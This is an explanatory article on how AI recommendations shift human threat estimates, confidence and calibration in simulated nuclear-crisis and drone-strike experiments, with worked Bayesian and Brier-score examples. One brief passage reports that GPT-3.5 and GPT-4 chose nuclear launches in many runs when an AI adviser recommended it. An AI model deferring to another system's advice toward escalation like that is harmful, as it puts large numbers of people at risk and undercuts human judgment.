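# How AI recommendations affect confidence and calibration in crisis experiments

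## Confidence, accuracy and calibration in AI-aided crisis decisions

An *AI decision aid* gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces want such aids for situations in which the evidence is poor and time is short, such as a possible missile launch, an unidentified aircraft, or a figure on a drone's video feed who may or may not be a fighter. The usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that they can catch the machine's mistakes. Whether they can depends on how the machine's output affects their own judgment, and in particular on whether it makes them right more often or only more confident. Researchers have studied people in similar situations, including a simulated nuclear crisis with an AI warning system. Their findings are easy to misread because different experiments used similar names for different measures.

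Nuclear early warning relies on satellites that look for the hot exhaust of a missile and radars that track objects in flight. Both produce false positives, as RAND explains, so American and Russian operators check whether both show a launch-like event at the same time. If the indication seems convincing enough, officials brief the country's leaders, who must decide whether to launch missiles in response. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes algorithms already in the US system that merge the raw sensor feeds and characterize the threat. It also describes programs in command centers that lay out options, since missile flight times leave little room for deliberation. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI was central to modernizing these systems and that human judgment would remain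 the final authority on nuclear use.

People still interpret what AI detects. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether the launch is a real threat, which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. This distinction mattered in January 1995, when Russian radars detected a real launch off the coast of Norway, but what looked like the start of an American nuclear attack was a weather rocket. According to the Arms Control Association, President Boris Yeltsin reported that the launch led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system.

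### Threat estimates, choices and confidence

A person making a crisis decision can report a *threat estimate*, which is the probability they give to an attack or to a target being hostile. Their choice is what they then do, such as launch, fire, alert a superior or wait. Their *decision confidence* is how sure they say they are that their own judgment or choice is right.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, provide terms for distinguishing these. They define a decision problem as having an uncertain state of the world (attack or no attack), a signal that correlates with the state (the warning), a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule that gives each action a value in each state. A rational person uses the signal to form a belief about the state, then picks the action with the highest expected score. The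 threat estimate is this belief, and an experimenter who knows the true state can score it directly.

Scoring an action, by contrast, requires a judgment about how bad each possible mistake would be. As a simplification, suppose that only two mistakes matter: escalating when there is no attack, which does harm W, and holding back when there is one, which does harm H. Escalating then has the lower expected harm only if the threat estimate is above W / (W + H). An official who thinks mistaken escalation is nine times worse than a failure to respond should wait until the estimate passes 90 percent, while an official with the opposite weighting should escalate once it passes 10 percent. If both have the same evidence and a threat estimate of 16 percent, the first should wait and the second should escalate. Neither has to misread the evidence for this to happen, because they disagree about which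 mistake is worse.

A choice is good if it was the best one given the information available and a scoring rule the person knew, regardless of the outcome. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a person who takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. Experimenters can therefore make choices scorable by announcing payoffs in advance. If they announce none in a crisis game, the share of players who escalate reflects both beliefs and values, so a rise in that share does not by itself show that players made errors.

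Confidence in a decision can be confused with an estimate of the threat. When the judgment is simply "hostile" or "not hostile", each can be calculated from the other. Somebody who is 80 percent sure that a contact (an object on a sensor display) is not hostile has a threat estimate of 20 percent. This no longer holds when the decision is about what to do. An officer may put the chance of attack at 16 percent and be 95 percent sure that waiting is right. An AI alarm that raises the officer's estimate from 1 percent to 16 percent may well make the officer less confident in waiting, and an AI all-clear can lower the threat estimate while raising confidence. So if an AI warning raises people's threat estimates in an experiment, that alone does not show that it made them overconfident.

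### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often judgments made at that confidence prove right. About seven in ten of the judgments that a well-calibrated operator makes at 70 percent confidence are correct. Calibration has to be assessed over many judgments because, as Friedman (2025) points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses it may have judged badly or been unlucky. Friedman plots the probability that people stated against the share of statements that were true, so perfect calibration is a straight line at 45 degrees. Friedman found national security officials heavily overconfident without any AI involved.

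The Brier score expresses the same comparison as a number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event was real and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores exactly 0.25, so that score is a convenient baseline for claiming not to know either way.

If an operator judges ten contacts hostile and states 60 percent confidence each time, but only six are hostile, the six correct judgments add 0.4² = 0.16 each and the four wrong ones add 0.6² = 0.36 each. The total is 2.40, and the score is the average, 0.24. If the operator states 90 percent instead, the correct judgments add only 0.01 each, but the wrong ones add 0.81 each, so the total rises to 3.30 and the score to 0.33. Accuracy is 60 percent in both cases, but the more confident operator's score is worse than the 0.25 an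 operator would get by stating 50 percent every time.

When every judgment carries the same stated probability f, and a share o of them prove true, the score splits neatly in two:

Brier score = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The left-hand term is the calibration gap, which is 0 for the first set of answers and 0.09 for the second. The other term, 0.24 in both, is the uncertainty that remains because the operator treats all ten contacts alike. No answer the operator gives can change that term, so the best policy is to state the frequency they actually believe is correct. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

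A well-calibrated operator may still be poor at telling hostile contacts from others. A second operator might partly sort the same ten contacts, stating 80 percent for five of them (four are hostile) and 40 percent for the other five (two are hostile). This operator is as well calibrated as the one who said 60 percent throughout, but has a better Brier score, 0.20 instead of 0.24, because the estimates partly separate the hostile contacts from the rest. An AI decision aid might help people separate cases or correct their level of confidence, and it could improve one while harming the other.

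*Confidence inflation* is a rise in decision confidence that exceeds any rise in accuracy. For example, people using an aid might go from 60 to 65 percent correct while their average confidence goes from 60 to 80 percent. A rise in confidence alone does not show inflation, because accuracy may have risen as much. The effect on calibration also depends on where people start. Those who start out underconfident, for example stating 55 percent confidence when they are right 70 percent of the time, can show confidence inflation and still end up better calibrated.

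Many experimenters measure confidence on a rating scale, say from 1 to 7. Such a scale can show that confidence went up, but not whether it was calibrated, because nobody can say how often a person who answers 6 should be right. Measuring calibration in the strict sense requires confidence stated as a percentage, or in a form that converts into one, and a fair number of judgments. An operator who states 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time in the long run will still get six or fewer out of ten right about one time in three.

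### How far a warning should move a person

Judging whether people trust a warning too much requires a standard for how much trust is right. Because warning sensors can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats the chance of attack as a degree of belief that should be updated after each signal. The update depends on how likely an attack was before the signal (the prior), how often the system detects real attacks, and how often it raises false alarms.

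Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 1 percent, and the system detects 95 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 5 percent of occasions when there is no attack. Over 10,000 occasions, it would sound 95 alarms for the 100 attacks and 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 occasions. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so when an operator hears one, the chance of an attack is about 16 percent.

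That figure surprises most people at first. The alarm is strong evidence, because it multiplies the chance of attack by sixteen. But attacks are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are real attacks. The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 99, and an alarm is 19 times as likely in an attack as otherwise (95 divided by 5), so the odds become 19 to 99. If the system raises no alarm, the chance of attack falls to about 0.05 percent.

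The probability of attack that an alarm implies depends heavily on the prior and the false-alarm rate. With a prior of one in a thousand, the same alarm implies a chance of attack of less than 2 percent. With a prior of 10 percent, which somebody might hold at the height of a confrontation, it implies 68 percent. If the prior were again 1 percent but the false-alarm rate were one in a thousand, it would imply about 91 percent. Nobody knows these inputs well for nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the evidence behind such probabilities may be thin and the figures imprecise, and asks how a prudent decision-maker should treat that added uncertainty. The benchmark is firm only in an experiment, where the experimenter can set the inputs and disclose them.

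Two kinds of information about an AI system matter for the calculation. A *reliability description* is what people learn in advance about how much testing a system has had or how often it is right. *Stated AI confidence* is the certainty the AI reports for a particular output, as a number or in words. Either can mislead. "Ninety-five percent accurate" sounds like a 95 percent chance that this alarm is real, when in the example the chance is 16 percent. A stated confidence of 90 percent may be the probability of attack with the low prior already included, or it may only express how closely a signal resembles a missile's. If it only expresses resemblance, the user still has to bring in the prior, but doing so when the prior is already included would count it twice.

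### When agreement is worth something

If a second alarm comes from a sensor with the same error rates, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 19, to 361 to 99, and the chance of attack goes from 16 percent to about 78 percent. This is the reasoning behind the US rule, described by Saltini and colleagues, that an alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. If the second alarm only repeats the first on another screen, the chance of attack stays at 16 percent.

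Independence here means that the sensors' mistakes have separate causes. A reflection that causes a false alarm on a satellite would rarely coincide with an electronic fault that causes one on a radar. But a harmless research rocket has a hot plume and a flight path, so it can set off both sensors, and using two adds little protection against that kind of false alarm.

When an AI reads the same feeds as the operator, its agreement is stronger evidence than a repeated alarm but weaker than a second sensor. A tired person may have misread a track, and the software may pick out a pattern that the person missed, so agreement lowers the chance of misinterpretation. It does not lower the chance that the data are wrong. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely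 to be a missile. If the sensor gets those measurements wrong, the software and the operator can reach the same wrong conclusion.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine a person's evidence with an AI's when the two partly overlap. It treats the evidence as a pool of cues, some seen by the person and some by the AI, and defines the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the two are equally well informed, the correct procedure is to add their evidence, expressed as log odds, and divide the sum by 1 + λ. If the operator's reading and the AI's each favor attack by 19 to 1, as in the example, the chance of attack is 78 percent with no overlap, about 34 percent when half of the AI's cues are shared, and 16 percent with complete overlap. A person who forgets to divide counts the shared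 evidence twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

The same formula shows how confidence can rise without any change in accuracy. If attack and no attack start out equally likely, dividing by 1 + λ never changes which side the evidence favors. A person who forgets to divide therefore reaches the same verdicts as one who remembers, and is right just as often, but states too much certainty. With half the cues shared, a person who should be 90 percent sure will report about 96 percent. When the person and the AI are not equally well informed, forgetting to divide can also reduce accuracy. Kong and colleagues' derivation shows that, at high overlap, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate, because it supplies more evidence to double-count.

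The value an AI adds therefore depends on who is using it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, defines the marginal value of an AI's information as the value of the AI's and the person's information together, minus the value of the person's alone. In this framework, assistance does harm when the behavioral penalty for combining the two sets of information badly exceeds the marginal value. A very accurate system that duplicates what its user already knows adds little value to offset that penalty.

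Human advisers raise the same problem. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) call the agreement that can arise when people gather opinions that depend on one another "spurious consensus." The opposite case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when a new early-warning system signaled a small salvo of American missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, Petrov refused to pass the alert on and later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His reasoning could have been mistaken, but it drew on evidence that did not come from the satellites.

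### Following advice and refusing it

*Automation bias* is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the available evidence shows it, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The term is easy to apply too freely, so the condition about available evidence matters. Someone who follows a usually reliable system, with no evidence in view to contradict it, is unlucky rather than biased when the system is wrong.

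*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Establishing it is hard because the experimenter needs to know how good the person's unaided judgment would have been. Refusing a single piece of advice that happened to be right is not enough. According to Hullman and colleagues, an experimenter can call participants biased, in this or any similar way, only after giving them enough information for a perfectly rational participant to find the best answer. If participants know neither how often attacks occur nor how often the AI errs, there is no correct level of trust against which to judge them.

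### The two basic designs

Experimenters usually measure the effect of advice in one of two ways. They ask each person for an answer before and after showing the advice, or they give the advice to only one of two groups and compare the groups' answers.

The before-and-after version is called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better (2026)* gives a typical example. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating. When the answers are numbers, researchers often compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), someone who starts at 150, receives the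 advice 163 and ends at 155 has given the advice a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. A threat estimate that rises from 20 to 35 percent after an AI estimates 80 percent gives a weight of 15/60, or 0.25.

With yes-or-no answers, the corresponding measure is *switching*, which means changing an initial answer after receiving advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Reliance is undefined when the two agree, because nobody can tell whose recommendation the person followed. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the model's advice only when it contradicted their initial answer, on the grounds that confirming advice would be redundant. This is reasonable for studying choices, but it removes the most interesting cases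 for studying confidence, since a person whom the AI agrees with has no reason to switch but may still become much more confident.

The switching rate is also a poor measure of whether people switched at the right moments. Suppose two operators each disagree with an AI on the same twenty contacts, where the AI is right on twelve and the operators are right on eight. The first operator follows the AI on exactly those twelve and gets all twenty right. The second also follows it twelve times, but the AI is wrong on six of them, and this operator gets only eight of the twenty right. Both have a switching rate of 60 percent. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

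The before-and-after design is useful because it shows how each person's answer and confidence change, but asking for an initial answer may affect both. People may defend an answer they have committed to, or grow more confident just from looking at the same problem again. Careful experimenters therefore include a control group that answers twice without receiving advice. The design also differs from much real work, in which an operator sees the sensor data and the machine's assessment on the same screen.

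Comparing groups avoids these problems. If participants are randomly assigned to have the AI or not, differences in average threat estimates, choices or confidence are the effect of having it, within sampling error. Researchers can also give every participant advice and randomly vary the description of the AI's reliability or its stated confidence. However, group comparisons cannot show which participants changed their minds. Average confidence may also stay the same even when individuals' confidence changes, if advice makes people surer when it matches their judgment and less sure when it does not.

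Crisis experiments have a further difficulty under either design, because a detailed scenario takes time and each participant may see only one. If 500 people face the same simulated false alarm, everyone who judges it real is wrong. Their average confidence depends heavily on the particular scenario, and researchers can't tell from the answers how often people with that much confidence are right in general. An experimenter can test whether an AI warning makes people more confident with one case and a comparison group, but measuring calibration requires many cases with known answers, some of them real attacks and some not.

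## A simulated nuclear crisis with an AI warning system

The experiment closest to Petrov's situation is Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis, summarized in *AI-nuclear integration*, his post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, 113 people worked through imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In the last crisis, an AI system warned of an attack that the rest of the evidence did not support. People gave higher threat estimates and chose to launch more often when they had an AI that had not yet failed, but neither result is a measure of decision confidence. Burga wrote the thesis as a behavioral decision sciences student at Brown University, according to a profile by IAPS, a policy institute he later joined. The work it cites suggests that it dates from about 2024.

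### The five scenarios

Each scenario came with 25 early-warning indicators. Some were reassuring, such as a report of no abnormalities, and others were ominous, such as a sudden silence in communications that might mean the enemy had switched to secure channels before attacking. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read them, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch from 0 to 100 percent, and decide whether to strike first. Even if they spent all of that time reading, they had only about four seconds per indicator. They could only strike or not strike, which leaves out the middle course of putting nuclear forces on alert. Burga considers that course dangerous in itself, because the other country may see it as a sign of hostile intent and escalate in turn.

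The first four scenarios, shown in random order, served as training. After each one, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw only the indicators. Everyone else also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security data, although Burga had manipulated the outputs. For some of them, the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcome in all four training rounds. The rest saw the AI fail once by assigning a clearly unreasonable, high risk to a scenario whose indicators looked safe.

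In the fifth scenario, which was the test, the indicators did not look high-risk, but the AI estimated a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended a preemptive strike. Its assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators, so it was at most a second reading of evidence that participants already had.

### Eleven launches out of 35

| Group | Launches in the test scenario | Share | 95 percent interval |
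|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% | 3 to 23% |
| AI with no earlier failure | 11 of 35 | 31.4% | 19 to 48% |
| AI with one earlier failure | 4 of 44 | 9.1% | 4 to 21% |

Burga's summary gives the percentages without the group sizes, but only one set of whole numbers adds up to 113 and produces all three percentages. Those counts also reproduce the p-value of .967 that Burga reports for the difference between having no AI and having an AI that had failed.

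Eleven of the 35 people whose AI had a clean record launched a strike. If they had launched as often as those without AI, about three would have done so, so the main result depends on about eight people. The difference in launch rates is 23 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 40 points. Burga describes it as a more than threefold increase, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 12. If two of the eleven had not launched, a standard chi-squared test would not have found a significant difference at the 5 percent level. The AI probably did raise launches in this scenario, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

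The similar figures of 8.8 and 9.1 percent suggest, but only weakly, that an earlier failure cancelled the AI's influence entirely. The interval for the difference runs from −15 to 14 percentage points, so the AI may still have been causing a fair number of launches among people who had seen it fail. The evidence is firmer for a difference between the two groups of AI users. Those who had seen a failure launched 22 points less often than those who had not, with an interval from about 5 to 40 points.

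Of the 35 people with the apparently reliable AI, 24 refused its recommendation to strike, despite its perfect record. They had 1 minute and 45 seconds to decide.

### From threat estimate to launch

People whose AI had a clean record gave the test scenario significantly higher threat estimates than people without AI, but people who had seen the AI fail did not. Burga also fitted a logistic regression, a curve giving the probability of a launch at each threat estimate, and it classified 89 percent of the human decisions correctly. That figure can be misleadingly high if most decisions were not to launch, because always guessing "no launch" would also score well. The area under the ROC curve is a better measure, and it was above 0.94. This means that if one picks a decision to launch and a decision to hold back at random, the launch will have had the higher threat estimate more than 94 times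 in 100.

People tended to launch once their estimate passed about 61 percent. Under the threshold W / (W + H), this fits someone who considers a mistaken strike only about one and a half times as bad as failing to strike before a real attack. Officials might set a much higher threshold. At 90 percent, for example, an official would not launch on an estimate of 67 percent, even after fully accepting the AI's number. The launch rate in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to what officials would do. The rise in threat estimates might apply to them more readily, since it does not depend on how participants weighed the two mistakes.

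The AI gave its 67 percent estimate and its recommendation together, so it is impossible to tell which influenced participants. One participant might adopt the estimate and launch because it exceeded their threshold. Another might decide to follow the recommendation, then report an estimate that justified it. In both cases, higher estimates would be associated with launching.

None of this shows that the AI made people more confident. A participant who would have put the chance of attack at 20 percent from the indicators alone might instead adopt the AI's 67 percent. That person would go from being 80 percent sure that no attack is coming to being 67 percent sure that one is. If there was no attack, their Brier score would worsen from 0.04 to 0.45, even though they had become less sure of their judgment. Participants may still have felt very sure that striking was right, but Burga's summary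 mentions no separate rating of that.

Accuracy is similarly hard to assess, since the test used a single scenario, which Burga chose because the AI's warning did not match the data. The AI with the clean record may well have improved people's estimates in the training rounds, where participants learned the outcomes, but Burga's summary does not compare the groups on this. The published results therefore cover the harm done by a bad warning but not any benefit from accurate assessments.

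### What four good rounds are worth

People trusted an AI that had just been right four times, which is weak evidence of reliability. If a system errs at a rate e, and its errors are independent, the chance of four rounds without an error is (1 − e)⁴. This equals 5 percent when e is about 0.53, so four clean rounds rule out only error rates above 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence level, ruling out error rates above 10 percent would take 29 clean rounds, and ruling out those above 1 percent would take 299.

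The 53 percent is an upper limit, and a sensible guess would be much lower. Someone who initially treated every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would put the chance of an error in the fifth round at one in six. Suppose this person reads the indicators as a 20 percent chance of attack, and would accept the AI's 67 percent if the system was working and disregard it if not. Their combined estimate should be five sixths of 67 plus one sixth of 20, or about 59 percent, just below the level at which people typically launched. Even this gives the AI too much weight, because a warning so far out of line with the visible data is itself a reason to suspect a fault.

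The calculation also treats all four rounds as tests of the same ability. The AI's false-alarm rate is what matters in the fifth scenario, and only rounds without an attack provide evidence about it. If two of the four rounds had no attack, a clean record would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78 percent.

It is also unclear what counts as an error when the AI gives a probability, since even if the system is well calibrated, no attack follows a 67 percent warning about one time in three. Four outcomes can expose a gross failure, such as near-certainty of an attack that never comes, but they are too few to show whether attacks follow such warnings 67 percent of the time or only 40 percent. Participants would have needed many more rounds, or a detailed description of the system's reliability, to work out a Bayesian benchmark.

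Burga defines automation bias in this experiment as the difference in launches between people with the apparently reliable AI and people without any AI. This is a reasonable measure of the AI's influence, but the influence is a bias only if the evidence available to participants showed that the AI was wrong. The indicators on the screen did not look threatening, but 68 percent of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and only 7 percent claimed expertise or knowledge in nuclear security. A novice with four seconds per indicator could reasonably assume that a system trained for the purpose would read them better. Some of the eight or so extra launches were probably automation bias, and some may have been ordinary deference by people who knew that they knew little, but the launch rates do not separate the two.

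### After one false alarm

Burga included an AI failure in training, partly to test whether the AI's influence depended on trust and partly as a possible remedy. He concludes that the remedy worked and that people who saw the AI fail seemed to rely on their own reasoning again.

Going by the error count alone, participants who saw the AI fail once in four rounds overreacted. Someone who started with no idea of the error rate should put the chance of another error at one in three, compared with one in six after four rounds without a failure. By the same calculation as before, their threat estimate should fall from 59 to 51 percent. In the experiment, however, the AI's warning no longer raised estimates significantly. A single failure is also weak evidence that a system is bad. A system that errs in one case out of ten has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in four rounds,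 so a trainee could come to trust or distrust it largely by luck.

But the count doesn't show what kind of failure they saw. The AI had rated a scenario high risk when its indicators looked safe, and it did so again in the fifth scenario. Anyone who noticed this had a good reason to disregard that warning, and a better one than a general error rate could provide.

At least three different lessons could explain a low launch rate in response to the false alarm. People may have learned to check the AI against the indicators, as Burga suggests. They may have learned only that this AI exaggerates when the indicators look safe, or they may have learned to ignore it altogether. Burga did not follow the test with a correct warning, which would have distinguished between these lessons. If the indicators were mixed and a real attack was on the way, people who were checking the AI against the data would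 take its warning as a reason to look again, and their threat estimates should rise above those of people without AI. People who had learned to ignore the AI would give the same estimates as people without it.

The difference matters in practice because an early-warning system is useful only if its operators respond to real warnings. Training that teaches them to disregard the system would keep false alarms from causing launches, but it would also lead them to ignore genuine ones. Burga recommends that operators train on various kinds of simulated failure, though he calls his evidence for this tentative. His participants reached the test scenario within a few scenarios of the earlier failure, and both involved the same type of failure. The experiment therefore does not show how long the caution lasts, or whether having seen a false alarm helps people when the AI misses an attack.

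The data may contain a partial answer. The training scenarios came in random order, so many participants who saw the AI fail must then have had at least one more training round in which it was right. Comparing their threat estimates in those rounds with those of people who had no AI would show whether they still used it at all. Burga's summary does not report such a comparison.

### Would a human adviser have had the same effect?

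Burga did not include a group that received its advice from a person. He acknowledges that a credible human analyst who gave the same assessment might have swayed participants just as much, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect.

Other nuclear experiments give some reason to take this seriously, because people's choices shifted a good deal with no machine involved. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, in which more people declined to launch when the list of options explicitly included declining. In another survey, Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, one that would kill two million, and no strike. More people chose the smaller strike when the larger one was also an option.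 *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on survey experiments with nearly 3,000 US participants, also lists such comparison effects among the factors that increase support for nuclear strikes. These researchers varied how they presented the options but not who gave the advice, so their experiments cannot fill the gap in Burga's design. They do show that a group that reads an extra paragraph recommending a strike might launch more often whatever its source.

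Burga's results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the words on the screen were enough by themselves to make people launch more often. People who had seen the AI fail read the same 67 percent and recommendation but launched about as rarely as people who read neither. People also took the adviser's record into account, though they might do the same with a human adviser.

How much the missing group matters depends on the government's decision. If it is considering adding an AI assessment where officers now work from raw indicators, the comparison with no advice is the right one, and it matters little whether a human could have misled the officers equally well. If the AI would replace a team of analysts, the relevant comparison is with those analysts, who also raise false alarms, and Burga's experiment provides no evidence on that comparison.

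### From volunteers to officials

The effect could be larger or smaller in a real crisis, and Burga gives reasons for both. People who rely on an AI to save effort might stop doing so when millions of lives are at stake, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and time pressure tend to worsen automation bias. A real system might also analyze thousands of indicators, so nobody could check its output the way Burga's participants could.

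Burga's last reason for expecting a larger effect is that real operators might have months or years of good experience with the system, instead of four rounds. More experience also gives operators better grounds for trust, up to a point. But real attacks are so rare that almost the whole record would consist of days on which the system correctly raised no alarm. Such a record is evidence that false alarms are infrequent, but not that the system can detect an attack.

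In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) simulated a nuclear crisis more realistically, in virtual reality, and released transcripts of what participants did, along with interviews held afterwards. They built the simulation to study whether a president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike, not to study AI advice. Similar interviews after Burga's failure condition would have let participants explain whether they went back to the indicators or just stopped listening to the AI.

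### Later work on AI advice in nuclear crises

Burga also ran the survey on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither launched in the test scenario without AI advice, but when the advice came from the AI with a clean record, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 percent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 percent. Both models are long out of date, and in newer work such as Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models play out the crisis themselves instead of advising people.

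No replication with human participants seems to have followed. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) still described a lack of good data on how AI advice affects nuclear decisions and called for experimental wargames, simplified games that researchers can run dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI support, to trace its effect. The conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) relies on behavioral theory and reported uses of AI targeting systems in Gaza and Ukraine to examine whether such support biases leaders toward escalation.

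The nearest thing to a follow-up is a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, which Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*. Groups that included strategic analysts, former military advisers and behavioral scientists played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second introduced deepfakes, cyber disruptions and AI-generated misinformation. The third added AI warnings that pointed out where bias might enter a decision, without recommending anything. Every group played the rounds in this order, so practice alone could explain a change from one to the next. Pogrebna and Paul give no launch rates, threat estimates or accuracy measures, and much of what they report is participants' opinion about how real leaders would behave.

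Burga's test scenario set the AI against the evidence and excluded cases where the AI agrees with what a group already believes. The workshop participants discussed those cases. One recalled that "the AI gave us confidence," and another that its output "confirmed what we were already thinking." They said that when the AI contradicted the group, people were more likely to set its output aside than to look into it. If this is right, confidence inflation would occur mostly when the AI agrees with the group, and Burga's launch counts would miss it. But these are recollections from a discussion, and a group whose AI agreed with it may have had good reason to feel more confident.

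The participants made an exception for people who are unsure of themselves, who might use the AI as a crutch. That would fit Burga's result, since most of his sample had no expertise to weigh against the AI's, but he does not say in his summary whether the novices launched more often than the others. One workshop participant also described the opposite mistake, in which an AI reports a low probability of conflict and a leader takes risks they would otherwise have avoided. Burga tested only a false alarm, so his result cannot show whether people would accept a false all-clear as readily.

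## Drone-strike simulations in which AI advice was random

Burga tested people on a single misleading warning, and his summary doesn't include a measure of their confidence in their decisions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had each participant make twelve judgments with known answers and rate their confidence before and after hearing an AI's opinion. They ran the experiment with 135 undergraduates and ran another with 423 American adults online. The AI took the form of a robot, and its advice was random. The researchers submitted the paper in October 2023, so their participants formed their expectations of AI before today's far more capable systems existed.

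### From first look to missile

Participants imagined flying an armed drone over twelve sites, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. At each site they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with no pause between them. Four had a checkmark, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde, meaning allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The photograph stayed on the screen for as long as they needed.

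After choosing "enemy" or "ally", participants rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). The robot then agreed on half of the trials and disagreed on the other half, whether or not the participant was right. Participants chose again and gave a second confidence rating. The robot commented on the new choice, and participants then decided whether to fire or withdraw. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right.

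To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so either mistake, firing on civilians or sparing enemies, would lead to civilian deaths. Because the researchers announced no payoffs, they could score only the identifications as right or wrong, not the decisions to fire.

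| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept it after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Fired or withdrew against their first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Confidence change, kept answer after agreement | +16 points | +16.1 points |
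| Confidence change, kept answer after disagreement | −9.5 points | −8.4 points |
| Confidence change, reversed after disagreement | −0.5 points | +4.0 points |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, some participants sat near a life-size humanoid robot and the others saw it projected on a screen, but this had no detectable effect on reversals or confidence. The second compared an animated humanoid, a machine that looked nothing like a person but talked in the same way, and the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. People reversed their identifications in 67.9, 68.9 and 65.1 percent of disagreements respectively. The text version was almost as persuasive as the talking humanoid, so the results may apply to ordinary decision aids as well as robots. Similarly, when 199 people judged the direction of moving dots in *Perceptual judgments are resistant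 to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues, 2025), they followed advice from trustworthy-looking animated faces no more often than advice from untrustworthy-looking ones.

The direction of the advice mattered more. In both experiments, people who had first identified a target as an enemy changed their minds more readily than people who had first identified it as an ally. Participants therefore accepted an all-clear, which Burga did not test, more readily than an alarm. This was probably because, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest, they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

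### Where the fall from 70 to 50 percent comes from

UC Merced's news release, *Study* (2024), put the result more starkly than the paper did, reporting that first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and that final choices "fell to about 50%" after the robot's advice. The release seems to describe every trial, but the paper's figures cover only the trials on which the robot disagreed.

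There are only two possible answers, so reversing a right answer always makes it wrong, and reversing a wrong one always makes it right. Suppose that 70 percent of first answers are right and that people reverse a share r of their answers when the robot disagrees, without any sense of which ones are mistaken. They keep 0.7(1 − r) right answers and gain 0.3r from correcting wrong ones:

Accuracy after disagreement = 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r

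If people who are usually right reverse half of their answers, their accuracy falls to 50 percent. Random disagreement from the robot is enough to cause this, because they have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

When the robot agreed, almost everybody kept their answer, so accuracy on those trials can hardly have changed. Averaging across agreement and disagreement trials gives an overall accuracy of about 63 percent in the first experiment, down from 72, and about 53 percent in the second, down from 65. These losses of about 9 and 12 points are substantial, but they are half of what the release suggests.

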